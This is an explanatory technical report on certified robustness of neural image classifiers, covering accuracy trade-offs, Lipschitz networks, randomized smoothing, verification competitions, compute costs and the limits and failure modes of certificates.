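Wide margins are impossible if pictures of different classes lie too close together. Suppose a cat picture and a dog picture are less than twice the radius apart. The picture halfway between them is then within the radius of both. A classifier that is robust at both pictures must give the halfway picture the same label as each of them, so the cat and the dog get the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them.

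The Bayes error is the share of inputs that even the best possible classifier would get wrong, for instance because the same blurred picture could show either of two animals. Requiring robustness can raise this minimum, because the classifier must then give sufficiently similar pictures the same label, even if they show different animals. If real classes overlap in this way, better training cannot remove the accuracy loss.

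In 2019 Tsipras and others published a theoretical example in which accuracy and robustness necessarily conflict. Each input has one strong feature that is hard to alter but only fairly reliable, and many weak features that are almost useless individually but together identify the class nearly perfectly. An attacker can make the weak features indicate the wrong class by shifting each one slightly. A robust classifier can therefore rely only on the strong feature, which makes it less accurate.

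Mangal and colleagues object that the example assumes what it sets out to show, because it allows two natural inputs with different correct labels to be arbitrarily close, or even identical. They prefer the assumption from Yang and others (2020) that inputs with different labels are always at least twice the radius apart. Under that assumption, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Yang's team measured distances in standard image collections and found that the assumption held. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, adds that the classes are separated at far larger radii than researchers usually try to certify. Mangal and colleagues accept that a trade-off is unavoidable wherever the separation fails, so the dispute is mainly about which assumption fits real data.

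An attack creates new pictures, so distances between existing ones do not settle that question. Mangal and colleagues' argument also requires the correct label to stay the same throughout the allowed changes. Bartoldson and colleagues tested something close to this by showing people attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimated that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fit their original label. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. Human accuracy on the attacked pictures was therefore about 90%, and a network that matched human judgement would also seem to fail on the rest.

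The human study was small, and it allowed changes of 8 levels to every pixel value, which can alter what a person sees in pictures as small as CIFAR-10's. The total change is much smaller at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, so overlap probably explains little of the 18-point gap between LipNeXt's best certified accuracy and 100%. Overlap may matter more for certifying much larger changes.

### Loose bounds and restricted layers

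A certification method may exclude a classifier even if it is both accurate and robust. Mangal and colleagues describe how loose bounds could cause this. Training with these bounds can push the network towards a simpler function than robustness requires, which lowers clean accuracy.

With bound propagation, training on tighter bounds often produces worse networks, even though tighter bounds should help. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) reports results for the same small network trained on handwritten digits with several bounding methods. Plain interval arithmetic, the loosest method, led to a certified accuracy of 86.8%, while the tighter methods led to between 69.8% and 83.7%.

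Jovanović and colleagues proved that, with a perfect training algorithm, a strictly tighter method could never do worse than a looser one. Real training changes the weights in small steps and relies on the error changing gradually. Some tighter methods break that condition. One of them bounds the output of a ReLU from below by zero if the input range extends further below zero than above it, and by the input itself if the range extends further above. For an input between −1 and 0.99, the lower bound is zero. If a small change in the weights widens the range to between −1 and 1.01, the lower bound drops to −1. Other tight methods avoid such jumps but make the error very sensitive to small changes in the weights. Training can therefore miss good classifiers that satisfy the bounds.

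Leino identified a limitation of Lipschitz certificates that remains even with the exact Lipschitz constant. Most certified networks are piecewise linear, so the boundaries between their classes consist of flat pieces that meet at corners. The points at a distance r from a corner form a curve. But a small network's scores are also piecewise linear, so the edge of its certified region has a sharp corner where it should be round. The points between the round edge and the sharp one are robust, but the certificate can't cover them.

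In two dimensions, these points make up about 21% of the square of side r next to the corner. The share grows quickly with the number of dimensions, and by Leino's formula it is above 99% where ten flat pieces meet in ten dimensions. A network with more neurons can round off its corners. In Leino's two-dimensional example, two neurons were enough to separate the classes robustly, but certifying nearly all the points took 200. Networks with too few neurons learned a blunter corner. Leino suggests that this is partly why certified networks have low clean accuracy, and recommends replacing the piecewise linear functions with smooth ones.

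Certified training also restricts a network's layers. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Anil and others that a chain of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent even the absolute value function without weakening the gradients used in training. Networks that sort numbers within small groups can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function. In 2025 Murari and others showed that ReLU networks can too if each layer adds its result to its input. The choice among nonlinear functions that preserve information seems to matter little in practice. When Hu and colleagues replaced LipNeXt's nonlinear function with sorting, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only half a percentage point.

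The limit is stricter for image filters, the small grids of weights that ordinary networks slide across a picture to blur it, sharpen it or find edges. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter applied to a single channel, such as the red values, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, which must be 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the picture and, if the weight is −1, reverse the sign of its values. LipNeXt relies on these shifts and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Removing the shifts reduced its certified accuracy from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the network could no longer relate neighbouring pixels to one another.

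A network can still fit its training pictures under these restrictions. Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network for 3,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set and obtained almost perfect certified accuracy on those pictures, even at a radius of 1. Its certified accuracy on new pictures was much lower. At least on CIFAR-10, the main problem seems to be generalizing to new pictures.

### Why training may miss a robust classifier

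Leino proved that for well-separated data there is always a function whose margin at every point matches the true distance to the class boundary, so a simple Lipschitz check certifies every robust image. Mangal and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism, but they acknowledge that such a function may be hard to learn. Training uses only a limited number of images, and many functions fit them.

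Prach and Lampert proved a theorem about this difficulty. In their construction, each input is a list of numbers. All except the last are either 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns every combination of them to one of two classes. The last number is tiny, and its sign gives the class, so an ordinary classifier can always be right by reading it. But an attacker can erase that number with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to use the rule.

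A perfectly robust classifier exists, because rounding each large number back to 1 or −1 and applying the rule always gives the right class. But the rule has no pattern, so a learner knows it only for the combinations in its training data. With 22 large numbers, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and a training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, covers at most 1.2% of them. The learner can only guess the class of the others, so on average its robust accuracy is below 51%. The data needed grows exponentially with the length of the list.

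Real pictures are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found a similar structure in CIFAR-10. They split the variation among the pictures into 3,072 directions, ordered from strongest to faintest. Removing the strongest 512 left only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on that remainder still classified about 85% of new pictures correctly. The strongest 16 directions contain about 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network that used only those reached 43%. Ordinary networks can thus use faint details that a small attack would overwrite. When Prach and Lampert removed only the directions between the strongest 16 and the faint ones, ordinary training still reached 86%, while certified accuracy was only 35%.

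### More data and larger networks

If too little data is the main problem, more data should help. Prach and Lampert trained networks on smaller and smaller subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller ones to keep the total computation equal. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Extra computation without extra data helped much less.

If that rate continued, raising their 61.7% to 90% would take nearly six doublings, or about 2.5 million pictures. The true number is probably higher, because the gains shrank at high accuracies in their tests on handwritten digits. More data could come from generated pictures, which raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2%. Brau and colleagues report gains of up to 8 points for other networks, but doubt that designers can keep adding generated pictures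 indefinitely.

Larger networks help if they have enough data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, Hu and colleagues found that enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0%. Certified accuracy rose by 2 points at the smallest radius but fell by 2.6 points at the largest. Beyond that size, clean accuracy kept improving while certified accuracy declined. The larger networks were overfitting their margins to the training images, and adding generated images restored the gains.

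Increasing model size helped more consistently on ImageNet, which has more data. On a 400-class subset at a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer network four times as wide, giving it roughly 16 times as many parameters. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Increasing depth from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, but 128 layers did no better. On the full dataset, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters added only 1.3 points at radius 1. Increasing size alone is therefore a slow way to close a gap of tens of points.

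Nobody seems to have published a comparable long-range forecast for certified accuracy, but Bartoldson and colleagues made one for adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures and fitted a formula to the results:

error = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a, b and E are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and it is smaller when the generated images are more realistic.

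The formula predicts that even with unlimited, perfectly realistic training images, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, about the same as human accuracy in the study. The study's best network reached 74% after training on 300 million generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, which the paper equates to 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024.

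The forecast assumes that training methods stay the same, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will depend on better algorithms and network designs. They had already matched the previous record with 20% less training computation by choosing the network and data set sizes more carefully. Any ceiling on robustness also limits certified accuracy, which would therefore stay below about 90% for changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value, however good the proofs become, unless researchers stop counting altered pictures that no longer match their labels.

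## The compute and engineering cost

Certified models also take extra computing and engineering work. A company trains each version of a model once, computes a certificate each time it wants a proof about an input, and runs the model each time it needs a prediction. Methods that need little computation at one of these stages often need a lot at another.

| Method | Training | Certificate for one input | Prediction without a certificate |
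|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz networks | 1.1 to 2.4 times as long as for an ordinary network in one test | One run of the network, about 0.1 seconds for a street scene | One run, plus extra work for some layer types |
| Randomized smoothing | Ordinary training on noisy images | 60 to more than 100,000 runs, about 1 to 20 minutes for a street scene | Many runs, because the answer is a majority vote |
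| Bound propagation and complete verification | Ordinary training, or slower training that also computes bounds | From about two runs' worth of computation for intervals to more than 1,000 seconds for complete verification | One run |

The street scenes are photographs in which the network labels every pixel. Massena and colleagues timed a Lipschitz network and a smoothed network on these photographs, using an A100, a graphics processor (GPU) made for AI. The 20-minute figure comes from the paper that introduced a more elaborate smoothing method.

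### Why orthogonal layers are slow to train

Most Lipschitz networks keep their weight matrices orthogonal by computing them from unconstrained parameters with a fixed formula. Brau and colleagues point out that the program evaluates this formula for every layer on every forward pass during training. It also has to backpropagate through the formula to update the parameters. Once training ends, the program can store the finished matrices, and most layer types then run as fast as ordinary ones.

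One well-known formula is the Cayley transform. It starts from a matrix A in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal:

orthogonal matrix = (I − A)⁻¹ × (I + A)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. In two dimensions, A has one free number, and the result is a rotation by twice the angle whose tangent is that number. A value of 0.5 gives a rotation of about 53 degrees. The formula requires inverting a matrix. With standard methods, the number of operations grows with the cube of the matrix's width, so a layer twice as wide needs eight times as many. Other formulas replace the inverse with a matrix square root, which also takes a lot of computation.

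Making a layer orthogonal takes even more computation when the layer applies image filters. Sliding a filter across a picture is equivalent to multiplying by one enormous matrix, which has 65,536 rows for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with 64 channels. The Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, splits this matrix into 1,024 matrices of 64 by 64, one for each wave frequency. The program can make each of these orthogonal, but it then has to convert the data into waves and back at every layer, even after training. Turning the result into an ordinary filter would not help, because the filter would be as large as the picture.

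BRONet relies on Fourier transforms, which use complex numbers, or pairs of ordinary numbers. According to Hu and colleagues, standard training software needs roughly as much memory and computation for these as for 64-bit arithmetic. Designers of large networks prefer 16-bit formats such as bfloat16, which run much faster on modern chips, but BRONet can't take full advantage of them. LiResNet avoids the transforms by repeatedly estimating how much each block of layers magnifies a change. However, its numbers sometimes grew too large for bfloat16, so Hu and colleagues had to train it with 32-bit numbers.

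*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) introduced a simpler layer that rescales the columns of a matrix according to how much they overlap. For example, the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) each have an overlap of 1 with themselves and 0.6 with each other, so the method divides both by the square root of 1.6, or about 1.26. This reduces the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector from about 1.26 to exactly 1. The smallest factor becomes 0.5, so the layer also shrinks some useful differences, but this effect fades as training brings the columns closer to orthogonal. The method does not require computing a matrix inverse or matrix square root, and it works with any training objective.

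In 2024 Prach, Brau and others compared the main layer types on memory, speed and certified accuracy. Layers that add their result to their input performed better, but Prach and colleagues declined to name a best layer because the choice depends on the available memory and computing power, the architecture and the target radius.

### How LipNeXt reduced the overhead

Hu and colleagues removed most of these calculations from LipNeXt, whose training algorithm updates the orthogonal matrices directly. At each step it multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation, which is the exponential of a matrix A of the mirrored kind that the Cayley transform uses. An exact exponential takes a lot of computation, but large networks learn in small steps, for which the start of a series is accurate enough:

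exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2

The program uses this version when A is smaller than 0.05, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For larger steps it adds more terms. The procedure needs at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. In two dimensions, a step of size 0.05 would stretch vectors by about 2 parts in 10 million. Ten thousand such steps could stretch them by a total of 0.2%, so the program still has to reset the matrices from time to time.

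LipNeXt replaces image filters with shifts, which need no arithmetic, and its remaining operations are stable in bfloat16. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, a LipNeXt with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes for one pass through the ImageNet training images. BRONet took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters, and LiResNet took 5.3 minutes with 51 million. The networks differ in both architecture and number format, so these times don't show how much each change contributed.

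They also don't show how LipNeXt compares with an ordinary network. Massena and colleagues made that comparison for a different Lipschitz network, which labels the pixels of pet photographs. Training took 2.36 times as long as for the unconstrained version with 30 pictures per update, but only 1.09 times as long with 100. They attribute the drop to the program converting the weights once per update, however many pictures the update uses. That can't fully explain it, because the conversion would add the same time to every update, and the added time fell from about 0.11 to 0.02 seconds. Large batches also need a lot of memory. Their main experiments used batches of eight pictures, where the overhead may well have been higher.

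### The cost of noisy copies

Cullen and colleagues note that randomized smoothing only requires engineers to add steps before a network's first layer and after its last, so it suits almost any architecture. The extra computation comes from running the network on noisy copies of each input.

Suppose the noise level is 0.5, every copy receives the same label, and the user accepts a 0.1% chance that the reported radius is too large. The program can then certify a radius of 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000. Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. At 100,000 copies per picture, certifying every frame of a video at 30 frames per second would take three million runs of the network per second.

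The copies are independent, so a company can spread them over as many GPUs as it has. Cullen and colleagues count this as an advantage over bound propagation, which processes an input in a single pass but can run out of GPU memory on large models. Extra GPUs shorten the wait but do not reduce the total computation.

In Massena and colleagues' test on street scenes, smoothing at a radius of 0.17 took 60.3 seconds per scene with 60 copies and 63.3 seconds with 120. Because doubling the copies added only three seconds, most of the time must have gone into the statistical tests for about a million separate pixels. The Lipschitz network took about 0.1 seconds, although the smoothed network certified more pixels when it used 120 copies. The more elaborate smoothing method by Schuchardt and others used 153,600 copies and took 1,204 seconds per image.

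In another test, Massena and colleagues computed smoothing and Lipschitz certificates for the same Lipschitz network. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each input to certify more than the Lipschitz bound did, and at that point it was about 2,000 times slower.

### Why complete verification is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that complete verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them.

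Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions, each involving three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The goal is to make each variable true or false so that every condition is met. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that uses the same idea.

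In such a network, each variable is an input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. A single ReLU can represent the condition above by computing max(0, y − x − z). The result is 1 for the only combination that violates the condition (x false, y true, z false) and 0 for the other seven. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these results over all conditions, so it reaches 1 only if every condition holds. Two more ReLUs per variable measure how far its value is from the nearer of 0 and 1, and the second output adds up these distances.

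The verifier must check whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Such an input is exactly a solution to the 3-SAT puzzle. A program that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle. A puzzle with 100 variables and 500 conditions needs only 700 ReLUs, so even small networks can be hard to verify.

In October 2026 an AI system from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the hardest 3-SAT puzzles take exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked proof. Verification's link to 3-SAT is therefore no longer a reason to think that verification must take exponential time. But verification is still NP-complete, P versus NP is still open, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself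 make real networks quick to verify.

### What current verifiers can handle

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. The best evidence on these comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organizers run every verification program on cloud computers that cost the same. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 programs.

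The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with search. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, it splits the problem, for instance by fixing whether one ReLU is active, and computes tighter bounds for each part. It solved 94% of the problems in the main track (3,164 of 3,373), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives the sizes of some of the networks.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Time limit per problem |
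|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| Small transformers for images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes on average |

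The 94% solve rate is hard to interpret. Nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, but the image tasks exclude pictures that a simple method could already certify, which makes those tasks harder. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow the attacker to change only a single pixel.

Some designers also adapted their networks to the verifiers. The transformers have only two or three layers and use a simpler form of normalization than usual. For an object detector, the designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one. They also wanted to test a database system in which one small network chooses which other network to use. The verifiers could not handle that choice, so the designers trained a single larger network instead.

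A verifier can run out of time even on networks trained for certification. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method and used α,β-CROWN to check 10,000 pictures on each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and those alone took about 35 days of computing. On one wide network, 14% of the checks timed out. Each unfinished check counts against certified accuracy, even if the network is in fact robust on that picture.

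For the aircraft system, one proof can cover every situation in a given range of distances, angles and speeds, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat its work for each input. Engineers can complete these proofs before deployment, and the running system then needs no extra computation. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. This approach suits a network with five inputs whose meaning engineers understand. For photographs, nobody can describe the relevant range in that way, so the verifier needs a separate proof for each picture and small changes to it.

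### Converting an existing model

Many companies start from a model that someone else has trained, and they can't easily add a Lipschitz certificate to it. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. Multiplying the layers' norms is quick but gives a loose bound. A more accurate method solves a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over matrices that accounts for how the layers interact. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of ReLUs or similar units, so a network with ten times as many units takes about 1,000 times as long.

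Even an exact constant would not solve the problem, since it might only confirm that the network is fragile. Brau and colleagues stress that ordinary training does nothing to move class boundaries away from the training images.

The engineer therefore has to rebuild the network and train it again. Massena and colleagues' conversion of DeepLabV3, a standard network for labelling pixels, shows what this involves:

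- They replaced the image filters with orthogonal versions.
- Where the network adds the outputs of two branches, they halved the sum. Two branches that each pass on a change at full size could otherwise double it, and 20 such additions in a row could magnify it about a million times.
- Where the network places outputs side by side, they divided by the square root of the number of outputs.
- They replaced batch normalization, which divides values by their typical spread. If the spread is 0.1, the division magnifies every change tenfold. The replacement only subtracts the average.

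They also ruled out networks with attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form.

Smoothing adds noise to a classifier's inputs, and ordinary classifiers cope badly with heavy noise. In 2020, Salman and others proposed placing a second network in front of a pretrained classifier to remove the noise. The company can then use smoothing without retraining its classifier, but it must still run both networks many times for each answer.

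Each update to a model's weights requires new certificates, because the old ones no longer apply. A Lipschitz network that keeps its constraints during retraining provides these with its ordinary predictions, so recertifying it takes little extra compute. With smoothing at 60 seconds per picture, recertifying a test set of 10,000 pictures would occupy a GPU for about a week after every update.

### Software libraries

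Engineers can get much of the code they need from free libraries, but each library covers only part of the problem. DEEL-LIP (2021) and Orthogonium (2025) supply layers for Lipschitz networks. auto_LiRPA computes bounds for convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks and many nonlinear functions. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is a complete verifier.

auto_LiRPA shows the clearest signs of active maintenance. The nine-person team behind α,β-CROWN built its winning 2026 entry on the library, and at least one other entrant used it too. Marabou did not compete in 2026, although its developers had contributed one of the tasks. That does not mean they have abandoned it, but there is less recent evidence of its performance. DEEL-LIP and Orthogonium come from DEEL, a French research project with industrial members. Massena and colleagues, who belong to the same project, used both, so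 their work says little about how well the libraries serve outsiders. A company that relied on any of the four would depend on a small group of researchers.

The verifiers also require expertise. Kaulen entered a deliberately simple program, SuperSimple, partly to estimate what people without special knowledge could achieve. It searches for an attack and, if that fails, tries to prove robustness with standard bound propagation from auto_LiRPA. It solved 1,551 problems, less than half of the total, and produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Some of the stronger programs need a commercial licence for software such as MATLAB or the optimizer Gurobi.

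The options are also hard to compare. Cullen and colleagues complain that researchers rarely compare the resources that different families of methods require, and that VNN-COMP leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz networks. They recommend following OpenDP's example. OpenDP is an open library for protecting personal data in statistics, and its developers check both the code and the proofs behind it. Cullen and colleagues argue that this process quickly won it the support of researchers and developers.

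AI may reduce some of this effort. Wehbe and Bak used Claude Code, a coding agent, to create Vibecheck in two months. It finished second in 2026, solving 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. Their older program, nnenum, solved 1,378, though it attempted only about half of the tasks. Bak has written verifiers for years, so a company without his expertise might not do as well.

### Whether cost explains low adoption

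Companies still rarely use Lipschitz certificates, even though the compute they require has fallen. In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues published a certificate that needs only one ordinary run of the network. Four years later, Prach and Lampert's layers made training simpler, and with large batches the training overhead can be below 10%. If compute were the main obstacle, adoption should have risen as it fell, so compute can't explain why companies neglect these certificates.

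Compute and engineering demands better explain why the other methods are rarely adopted. Smoothing is too slow for most live systems, and complete verifiers cannot yet handle large networks with realistic changes to the input. To avoid both problems, a company has to give up its pretrained model, rebuild the layers, train again and accept lower accuracy. These drawbacks were minor for CERN's LHCb experiment. Its networks have only a few thousand weights, so training them takes little computation, and they lost no performance.

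LipNeXt is too recent to show whether faster training of large networks will change companies' decisions. It also doesn't help companies that want to keep their existing weights. Coding agents could soon provide a better test, because they reduce the work of rebuilding and checking a model. If certified models remain rare even when that work takes little effort, engineering effort was probably not the main barrier either. Weak demand is already a plausible alternative explanation, since few of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed had tested their models against attacks.

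## What a certificate leaves uncovered

Demand for certified models may be weak partly because a certificate covers less than a user would expect. It guarantees only that the model's answer to one input stays the same within a stated distance of that input. It does not guarantee that the model's answers are correct or that attacks on it will fail, though someone who hears that a model is certified may assume either.

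### Certified wrong answers

A weak model's valid certificates are often for wrong answers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports that a small network's answers were certified on 46.1% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures at a radius of 0.141, but were both certified and correct on only 36.0%. More than one in five certificates were therefore for wrong answers, even though nobody had attacked the pictures. On handwritten digits, which are easier to classify, about one certificate in 280 was for a wrong answer.

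Researchers can leave these cases out of certified accuracy because they know the correct labels, which a deployed system does not have. Cullen and colleagues therefore define a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest input that receives a different answer, whether or not the current answer is right. Their extreme example is a classifier that gives the same class a probability of 75% whatever the picture. If the other 25% goes to a single class and the noise level is 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every picture a certified radius of about 0.34.

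*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack that makes changes larger than the certified radius but still hard to notice. The attack penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in overall colour, and changes that affect red, green and blue differently, so the result resembles a soft shadow. It also moves the picture far enough into a wrong class that nearly all its noisy copies receive the same wrong label, which is what randomized smoothing needs to certify a large radius.

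In one case, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.13 and the altered, misclassified version had 0.24. The less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every picture for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. On CIFAR-10 with a noise level of 0.5, the attacked pictures had an average radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the attacked pictures had a smaller average radius than natural ones (0.38 against 0.61), so a small radius might be a warning sign there. A large radius doesn't prove that a picture is safe, even though all these certificates were technically true.

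Mangal and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this, but their proof applies only if the attacker changed the original picture by no more than the certified radius. In that case, a picture on which the model's answer is certified can't be an adversarial example, because the original lies within the radius of the altered picture and the model gives both the same answer. Ghiasi and colleagues' attack goes beyond the radius, so the proof doesn't cover it. Someone who receives a picture usually has no original to compare it with, and so can't check whether the attacker stayed within the radius.

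Certificates can also help attackers, who can skip the region certified to contain no successful attack. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### What to do with uncertified inputs

Certified accuracy is measured on a test set. Mangal and colleagues prove that no attack within the radius can push accuracy on new inputs below the certified accuracy. This requires that the correct label stays the same throughout the allowed changes and that new pictures come from the same source as the test pictures. With a large test set, chance adds little error. For 10,000 pictures, by a standard statistical bound, the true figure is at most 1.2 points below the measured one, with 95% confidence. A change of source matters more, because a company that tests a model on summer streets has no such bound for winter ones.

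Even a reliable average doesn't show whether the next picture is protected. To establish that, the system has to try to certify each picture as it arrives and have a fallback when it can't, such as rejecting the picture or sending it to a person. On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, a system that did this with the largest LipNeXt network would abstain or give a certified wrong answer on 58.8% of pictures. If it answered every picture anyway, its uncertified answers would have no guarantee.

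Abstention also gives attackers a new target. Suppose a system accepts only answers with a certified radius of at least 0.14, and a picture has a radius of 0.20. An attacker can reduce that radius to 0.10 by moving the picture 0.10 towards the class boundary. The system then abstains, although its answer is still right and no attack of size 0.14 on the original picture could have changed it. Leino, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2022) that every defence of this kind is over-cautious, including those that use complete verification.

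An attacked picture is certain to keep its label and pass the check only if the original has at least twice the required radius. The certified accuracy of the best LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 falls by 13 points between radii of 36/255 and 72/255. For up to 13 of every 100 pictures, an attacker could therefore make the system reject a picture it would otherwise have answered correctly.

An attacker who can tamper with training may do more damage. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) shows that such an attacker can use the training data or the training objective to plant hidden triggers that reliably make a certified model abstain. The fallback for rejected inputs would then need enough capacity to handle them all. If the fallback is a team of human reviewers, that capacity could cost more than the model saves.

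### How small the certified changes are

The standard radius on CIFAR-10, 36/255, allows very little change to a whole picture. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, each value moves by 36 divided by the square root of 3,072, or about 0.65 of one brightness level out of 255. A radius of 1 on an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels allows a similar change, about 0.66 of a level when spread evenly over 150,528 values.

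An ordinary image file stores only whole levels. The table compares some changes to a CIFAR-10 picture with the certified radius.

| Change | Euclidean size as a multiple of 36/255 |
|---|---|
| One value by 36 levels | 1 |
| 1,296 of the 3,072 values by one level | 1 |
| Every value by one level | 1.5 |
| Every value by 8 levels | 12 |
| Shifting a half-dark, half-light picture sideways by one pixel | 35 |
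| Turning a black patch of 5 by 5 pixels white | 61 |

The shifted picture has one vertical edge, and its two halves differ by half the brightness scale. Brightening a whole picture by one level is outside the certificate, although nobody would notice the change. The network may well resist it, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that. Cullen and colleagues point out more generally that current certificates are often too small to rule out imperceptible attacks.

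A certificate also weakens when the attacker's changes are limited in a different norm. For an input with d values, Cullen and colleagues give the conversion:

guaranteed radius in norm q = certified radius in norm p × min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p))

For a Euclidean certificate, p is 2. For an attacker who may change every value by up to a fixed amount, q is infinite and 1/q is zero. On CIFAR-10 the factor is then 1 divided by the square root of 3,072, or about 1/55, which reduces 36 levels to the same 0.65 as before. Researchers usually test against this kind of attacker at 8 levels. Converting in the other direction doesn't help much either, because a certificate that covers changes of up to 8 levels in every value does not cover a change of 9 levels in one value.

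Norms describe rotations poorly, because turning a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixel values, some of them by a lot, but leaves its meaning intact. Researchers can handle rotations by certifying a range of angles instead of a range of pixel values. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) did this with a framework called TSS and reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. A user who worries about rotations, patches and small pixel changes would need a separate certificate for each.

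New objects are even harder to cover. A certificate for a photograph of an empty road does not cover the same road with a pedestrian on it, because the pedestrian changes far too many pixels, and it does not show that the network would recognize the pedestrian. Moving one object in the background can make an object detector miss others, according to work by Rosenfeld cited in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Engineers can't write down all such scenes as a set of allowed changes.

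### Errors in the certifier

The program that computes certificates can also be wrong. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to get false certificates from software that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021 for training and certifying Lipschitz-based networks.

The most damaging problem came from underestimated norms. The software estimates a layer's spectral norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix and its transpose and rescales the result to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the programmers divided by the length plus one billionth. If the weights are so small that the length falls below one billionth, the added billionth is the larger part of the divisor, so the vector shrinks at every step and the estimate comes out too low.

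Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those in its last. The two changes cancel out, so the network was as fragile as before. The software still reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on the 10,000 test digits at a radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the digits it had certified.

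The second error was that, when comparing the top score with the others, the software left out every class tied for the top. If all the scores were equal, it had no other scores to compare and certified the answer at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such a tie. The third error was in rounding. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, the software rounded the Lipschitz constant to zero when the weights were extremely small, which also made every radius certifiable.

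An honest developer is unlikely to produce such tiny weights by accident. The danger is greater for a company that downloads a model from a stranger and uses the certifier to check the stranger's claims.

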